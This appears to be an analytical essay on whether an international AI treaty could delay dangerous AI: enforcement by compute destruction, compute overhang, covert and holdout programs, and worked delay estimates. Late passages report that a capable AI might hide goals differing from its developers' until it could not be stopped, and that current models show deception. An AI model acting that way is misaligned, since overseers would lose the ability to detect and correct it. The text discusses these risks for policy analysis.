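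The main criticism is that such threats aren't believable. Bombing a data center in the United States or China could start a nuclear war, and it would be hard to know when the danger justified the risk. In an exchange with the AI Futures Project, one critic pointed out that radar can detect a missile launch, but nothing gives such a clear warning in AI. Governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree. A leader would be tempted to wait for better evidence, and the last stage of AI development might be over before that evidence came.

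Governments could still try sabotage, which is less likely to start a war than an open attack. They could also agree in advance to make their data centers vulnerable to each other, as in Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction. Under that plan, China could destroy American data centers in Mongolia or switch off their chips, and the United States could do the same to Chinese data centers in Canada, so neither would have to attack the other's territory.

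Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that this would work. A few days' delay in detecting the violation could be too long, and the violator might have disabled the off switch or prepared to defend its data centers. He worries most that the other government would choose not to act. If China destroyed America's data centers, it would expect to lose its own. Both countries would also have to lose their chip factories and robots, since the violator could otherwise rebuild quickly. Davidson thinks this would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

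He suggests that, as the danger grows, highly reliable AI systems could carry out the attack without waiting for human approval. That would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could then cause an economic disaster. The critic of Plan A adds that a government might use its power over the other's data centers for unrelated reasons, such as its own economy depending less on AI. The plan also sets no formal procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. A co-author replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than none, and invited critics to propose a better one.

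People disagree about how often governments would need to use force. In another online exchange, one participant thought that if the United States and China were frightened enough to sign such a treaty, neither would want to cheat. Another replied that each could still gain an advantage by going slightly further than the other. On this view, fear would lead them to agree on a lower limit, but they would still be tempted to exceed it. The first participant thought governments sometimes keep their word anyway.

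### What builds up while a treaty lasts

A treaty can also fail without anyone cheating. A new government might withdraw, or voters might stop believing in the danger. If the members have built many data centers by then, they could immediately use them for the training the treaty had banned. This unused capacity for training is called a compute overhang.

Plan A would create a large one. According to Forethought, the world's AI computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the treaty collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Companies would also have published algorithms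 that the treaty had forbidden them to use, and anyone could use them immediately.

A commenter on Forethought's argument objected that computing power can't shorten every step. If an experiment takes a week, researchers have to wait a week for the result, however many chips they have. This is a good reason to doubt the most extreme figures, but an explosion that took a month instead of a year would still leave governments little time to react.

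The overhang would shorten the delay by less than these speeds suggest. Suppose the leaders had one year of work left when they stopped in 2030, and the treaty collapsed in 2033. At the old pace, dangerous AI would arrive in 2034, three years later than without a treaty. With the overhang, it would arrive within weeks of the collapse, so the treaty would have delayed it by two years. A more serious problem is that the overhang would eliminate the final year of gradual progress, when people might have seen the danger and stopped. The overhang could also make a collapse more likely, since a government that feared a sudden burst of progress elsewhere would be tempted to move first.

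How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the treaty. Davidson considers it a minor drawback if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly have killed everyone anyway. It is a much more serious one if a shortage of computing power would have prevented the explosion, because Plan A would remove that obstacle.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* notes that the AI Futures Project's main answer to discovered cheating or a failed treaty is mutually assured compute destruction. That deterrent therefore works only to the extent that each government is willing to destroy the other's data centers.

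Davidson leans toward reversing the plan's approach of adding chips while holding back algorithms. Governments would ban new chips and chip factories at first and let algorithms improve slowly. They could add chips later if this proved unsafe, but would find it very hard to give up valuable data centers they had already built. He accepts that better algorithms would leak to covert programs, and that AI built this way might be harder to understand. Another suggestion from the online discussion is to destroy many existing chips as part of the deal, so that if it collapsed, countries would need years to rebuild.

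### Whether the leader would still be ahead

If Plan A collapsed, the United States would have lost much of its advantage over China. Before the deal, it would have 80% of the world's AI computing power and China 8%, according to Forethought's account of the plan. By 2040, the shares would be 35% and 20%, and China would have had full access to the published algorithms. If ten times the computing power makes research five times as fast, US research would go from five times as fast as China's to one and a half times as fast.

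Destroying the data centers would restore the earlier balance in chips, because each country would keep a reserve in proportion to what it had before the deal. But China would still have the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Davidson fears that a Chinese victory would probably lead to a worldwide dictatorship, but he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

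Losing the US lead counts against the treaty only to the extent that the United States would otherwise have kept it. The critic of Plan A isn't sure it would have, since China already leads in electricity, batteries and industrial robots. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, it would have less reason to want a deal, but the United States would have more. Under MIRI's halt, the United States would probably keep more of its lead because China couldn't legally train large models either, though theft could still reduce that lead.

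### Whether a flawed treaty is worse than none

The critic in the original LessWrong exchange feared that cautious developers would obey a treaty while authoritarian governments kept developing AI. In that case, the treaty would delay dangerous AI by a few years, but those governments would then control it instead of the cautious developers.

An invented example shows when this would make the treaty a mistake. Suppose that without a treaty, careful developers build superintelligence first, with a 30% chance of catastrophe. If the treaty holds, they have time to reduce that risk to 10%. If it fails, a reckless government gets there first, with a 50% chance of catastrophe. The treaty then reduces the risk only if it has a better than even chance of holding. But if the risk without a treaty were also 50%, a treaty with any chance of holding would reduce it.

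The argument therefore works only if careful developers are much safer than their rivals. MIRI doesn't think they are, because it believes nobody knows how to control superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect developers to lose control if they let AI improve itself at full speed. They add that competition makes everyone less careful, and that officials afraid of losing a race might accept a risk above 10%. When Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk at three in a million.

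Careful developers would keep their chips and many of their staff, so they could resume if a rival came close to overtaking them. Resuming in time is easier against a holdout, which works openly, than against a covert program. But resuming would end the treaty and restart the race, with whatever overhang had built up.

The danger is greatest if the United States stops alone, because China could reach the same point in about seven months and continue. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare that regulating AI at home first would make a deal with China more likely. The United States could regulate first without giving up its lead, for example by requiring inspections before it requires a halt. If China then joined and accepted inspections too, the critic's argument would apply mainly to smaller holdouts with few chips, and the careful developers would have much longer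 to respond.

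## Adding up the delay

Published figures for the delay range from a year to several decades. Most are goals or scenario assumptions, and a few are forecasts. For a covert program with 500,000 H100-equivalents, a rough calculation gives a delay of six months to 14 years. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how fast the program could improve its algorithms.

### What the published figures mean

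Plan A's ten years, from 2030 to 2040, come from a fictional scenario in which America "makes only good choices", as Astral Codex Ten describes it. They reflect what the authors think a well-run treaty could achieve. The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20%, according to the summary of an interview with Kokotajlo by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

In another branch of the scenario, China runs a covert program. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement inferred that this program would reach superintelligence in about 2044, and was baffled that it would need more than ten years to do what racing developers would have done in one. The project attributes the slow pace to how few chips the program has. The 2044 date is closer to a forecast, because it comes from the project's model of AI progress.

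The participant who thought chip restrictions alone could buy 15 to 30 years appears to work for Lightcone, the organization that runs LessWrong and helped produce the scenario. This estimate is also a forecast, but it came without a calculation. The participant also favors Plan S, a halt much like MIRI's that is intended to buy more than 25 years.

MIRI's goal is a delay of "decades". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the research needed to build advanced AI safely might take that long, but that estimate doesn't show that a treaty could provide the time. Scher and colleagues expect a delay of six months or a couple of years from agreements that leave some countries out.

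The smallest target comes from Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wants developers to slow down without stopping, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

One proposed measure is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project and wants a much longer slowdown. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has promised to try would add two to four weeks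 of delay if it lasted throughout this period. On these estimates, gaining even one year would require far longer waits or additional limits.

### The date without a treaty

How much time a treaty buys depends on when dangerous AI would have arrived without it. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose medians run from 2028 to 2033. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before AI research is fully automated, so the calculation below counts AI that can automate AI research as dangerous.

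Suppose a treaty takes effect at the start of 2027, two years before dangerous AI would otherwise arrive, and that dangerous AI would take 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods. Nobody knows the true requirement, but 10²⁹ is within a factor of three of the 4 × 10²⁸ that a commenter quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* gives for the superintelligent AI in the project's earlier scenario. Berg and Ho estimate that an American national project with 27 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days.

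The two assumptions are also consistent with each other. If the leaders' largest runs use 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP when the treaty starts, they fall short by a factor of 83. If training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold a year, the leaders would close that gap in 1.8 years.

### A covert program

A hidden stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents performs about 6.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year, a sixteenth of the requirement. Suppose the program improves its methods until one year of training is enough, and then trains for a year. If its methods become *a* times as efficient each year, it finishes after

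ln(16) ÷ ln(*a*) + 1 years

With a yearly gain of 3, the program takes 3.5 years. Dangerous AI would have arrived after two years without the treaty, so the treaty delays it by 1.5 years. With 100,000 chips, the shortfall is a factor of 79, and the same program takes five years. The table also gives the chance that nobody discovers the program before it finishes, assuming a detection rate of 20% a year.

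| Yearly gain | 500,000 chips: years to finish | Time bought | Still secret | 100,000 chips: years to finish | Time bought | Still secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.5 years | 57% | 3.4 | 1.4 years | 46% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 years | 46% | 5.0 | 3.0 years | 33% |
| 1.5 | 7.8 | 5.8 years | 18% | 11.8 | 9.8 years | 7% |
| 1.3 | 11.5 | 9.5 years | 8% | 17.7 | 15.7 years | 2% |
| 1.2 | 16.2 | 14.2 years | 3% | 25.0 | 23.0 years | under 1% |

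A program that progresses slowly also has to stay hidden for longer. If the chance of discovery is 20% a year, a program with a gain of 3 has a roughly even chance of finishing before someone finds it, and one with a gain of 1.2 will almost certainly be found first. But the 20% is an assumption. At the 11% a year suggested by past weapons programs, the chance of staying secret until the program finishes rises to 66% for a gain of 3 and 15% for a gain of 1.2. Governments also have to act on a discovery in time.

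The LessWrong post *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* helps in choosing between the rows. It uses the AI Futures Project's model to compare two developers whose computing power has stopped growing, one with a tenth as much as the other. The smaller developer has fewer chips for both experiments and training, so its methods also improve more slowly. It takes about six times as long to move from one capability level to another, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

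The post's guess is that methods now improve about tenfold a year. At a sixth of that pace, they would improve 1.5-fold a year, with an 80% range of 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold. If methods now improve only threefold a year, as the best-known measurement suggests, a sixth of the pace would be 1.2-fold. This makes the lower half of the table more believable than the top row, although the model relies partly on a poll of AI researchers. The covert program might also do somewhat better than the post implies, since 500,000 chips is more than a quarter of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

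The one-year limit on training partly causes the long delays in the bottom rows. A program whose methods improved slowly would finish earlier if it started training sooner and trained for longer. The quickest schedule uses a training run of 1 ÷ ln(*a*) years, where *a* is the gain. That is about 11 months at a gain of 3 and five and a half years at 1.2. With 500,000 chips and a gain of 1.2, that schedule shortens the whole effort from 16 years to 11.

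Other simplifications make the program look faster than it would be. The table assumes that every chip goes to the final training run. If the program kept three-quarters of its chips for experiments and for running its models, it would need another 1.3 years at a gain of 3 and another 7.6 years at a gain of 1.2. The table also ignores chip failures, which do the most damage to programs that have to run for a decade.

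### A holdout state

A holdout state works in the open, so the detection rate doesn't matter, but it starts behind. Suppose it gains tenfold a year by copying the leaders' methods until it catches up, then progresses at the yearly gain in the table. China starts seven months behind with 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and its stock grows by half each year, roughly what Huawei's expected output in 2026 would add. The other two holdouts start two years behind and get no new chips. One has 750,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as Europe, and the other has 50,000.

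| Holdout | Time bought at a yearly gain of 3 | At 1.5 | At 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, after the United States halts alone | 0.3 years | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |
| A region with 750,000 chips | 2.1 years | 5.8 years | 8.9 years |
| A state with 50,000 chips | 4.6 years | 12.4 years | 19.3 years |

At a gain of 3, the first two rows come close to the six months and the "couple of years" that Scher and colleagues expect. The LessWrong commenter's estimate of a decade looks wrong for China but reasonable for a newcomer with few chips. China's row changes little with the rate of algorithmic progress because its factories keep adding chips. If a coalition could stop that growth completely, then at a gain of 1.3 the treaty would buy nearly five years instead of 1.5 years.

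Sanctions or sabotage could lengthen all these delays, but a rich government might buy far more than 50,000 chips if it saw a treaty coming.

### Collapse after five years

Suppose instead that nobody cheats, but the treaty collapses at the start of 2032. Under a halt like MIRI's, a leading company might get back the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If methods had improved by a factor of only 1.2 a year, dangerous AI would by then require 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The company would need 1.8 years to do that much computation using all its chips, so the treaty would have delayed dangerous AI by 4.8 years.

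With a hundred times as many chips, the same training would take about a week. Forethought expects computing power to grow that much in the first three years of Plan A. Experiments would take longer than a week, but extra chips can save at most the two years of work that remained when the treaty began. A treaty that collapses in year five therefore buys between three and five years, as long as it has held everyone back until then.

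More chips would also help a cheater before the collapse. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a follower working in secret could reach the leader's frozen level sooner, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the paper's model, a follower six months behind in capability catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much computing power as the leader, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

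One of Plan A's authors puts the chance that the deal dissolves or becomes badly weakened within five years at roughly 35 to 40%, with wide uncertainty. If the risk stayed the same, the deal would have about a 40% chance of lasting ten years without either happening. At a yearly gain of 1.3, a covert program with 500,000 chips would still be more than six years from finishing when the treaty collapsed, so political support would matter more than a few extra hidden chips. At a gain of 3, the covert program would have finished before year five.

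### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one input at a time from a baseline in which a covert program has 500,000 chips and a yearly gain of 1.5. In that baseline, the treaty buys 5.8 years.

| Input | Range | Time bought |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain | 3 to 1.2 | 1.5 to 14.2 years |
| Hidden chips | 1.5 million to 100,000 | 3.1 to 9.8 years |
| Training compute required | 4 × 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP | 3.6 to 11.5 years |
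| Arrival without a treaty | End of 2030 to end of 2028 | 3.8 to 5.8 years |

The yearly gain has the largest effect, and it also determines how much the other inputs matter. Giving the program ten times as many chips saves it about two years if the yearly gain is 3, and nearly nine if it is 1.3. Each chip a government found would therefore delay the violator longer if the government could also slow the violator's research.

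The last row is misleading, because the arrival date and the required compute should change together. If dangerous AI is four years away instead of two, it probably needs far more than 10²⁹ FLOP. At the leaders' pace assumed above, four more years of progress means it would need 2.5 × 10³¹ FLOP. A covert program with 500,000 chips and a yearly gain of 3 would then take 8.5 years, and the treaty would buy 4.5 years instead of 1.5. People who expect dangerous AI later should therefore expect a treaty that starts now to buy more time.

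The delay also depends on timing when force replaces a treaty. A commenter on the LessWrong post about reduced compute, who had modeled strikes on AI hardware, considered a 90% cut in the leading laboratory's present and future computing power, together with an attack on the chip supply chain. The estimated delay was about 7.5 years if this happened early, but only six months if it happened just before superintelligence would have finished training.

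A sudden breakthrough could make all these numbers too high, because the calculation assumes steady progress. A participant in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replied that such breakthroughs have rarely come from work using much less compute than the frontier, and saw no clear reason why Plan A would make them more common. This is somewhat reassuring for a treaty that lasts a few years, but less so for one meant to last 25, because people would have much longer to find a breakthrough.

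### What people could do with the time

A pause can add risk if nobody learns anything from it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that is in danger for as long as it holds a capable AI system. If computing power doesn't grow during such a pause, the pause prolongs the danger. If computing power grows, the laboratory gets through the later stages faster, which can make up for the wait. In the model, this happens only if the pause begins before month 12.8, and later pauses raise the risk. The result also depends on assuming that going faster doesn't make each step disproportionately more dangerous.

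Amodei thinks researchers could now learn a great deal. He considers the pause proposed in 2023 pointless, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant extent. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behavior, so researchers can study it directly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants developers to use the time to run their operations more carefully, work on aligning AI with human values, test models for longer, and improve interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

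This is a good case for the first extra year, but it doesn't show that two years would be enough. Lifland says the AI Futures Project doesn't believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

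Kokotajlo gives several reasons for expecting the work to take longer than a few months. A capable AI system might realize that its goals differ from its developers' and hide this until they could no longer stop it, so testing wouldn't reveal the most important failures. Researchers might have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and retrain a model with a different design. Safety measures could also slow each training run.

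He doubts that even a decade would be enough if only humans did the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers, as good as human ones and thinking a hundred times faster, could solve the problem in a few years if they were trustworthy. How much ten years could achieve therefore depends on whether people can safely build such researchers during the treaty. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo still sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A.

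Plan A allows AI progress to continue mainly for this reason. One of its authors argues that if the deal dissolved after three years, better AI systems would already have produced useful safety research under Plan A, whereas a halt would have produced much less. A critic replied that current AI isn't good at the exceptional research that alignment most needs, so better models wouldn't save enough time to justify the risk of building them. If the critic is right, a halt would lose little by not building better models, but people would still have to do the research themselves, which could take decades.

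Governments could also use the time to make the treaty harder to break. Two years might be enough to design a monitoring processor for AI chips, but probably not to install it everywhere. The Oxford-based group that studied verification wanted five years of serious work. *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that in *AI 2040*, AI lie detectors become reliable only in 2037. The treaty would therefore have to last for most of a decade before inspectors had such tools. A covert program that survived the early years could then face a much higher detection rate than 20%.

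Some supporters of a longer halt would use it to make people more intelligent, so that future researchers had a better chance of solving alignment. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion thinks genetic engineering of embryos is quite likely to work within a couple of decades, but the children would then have to grow up. One of the scenario's authors doubts that this is as important as others think, and says that raising the whole population's intelligence this way is almost impossible in less than 30 years. The author also worries that some of the more intelligent people might build superintelligence faster.
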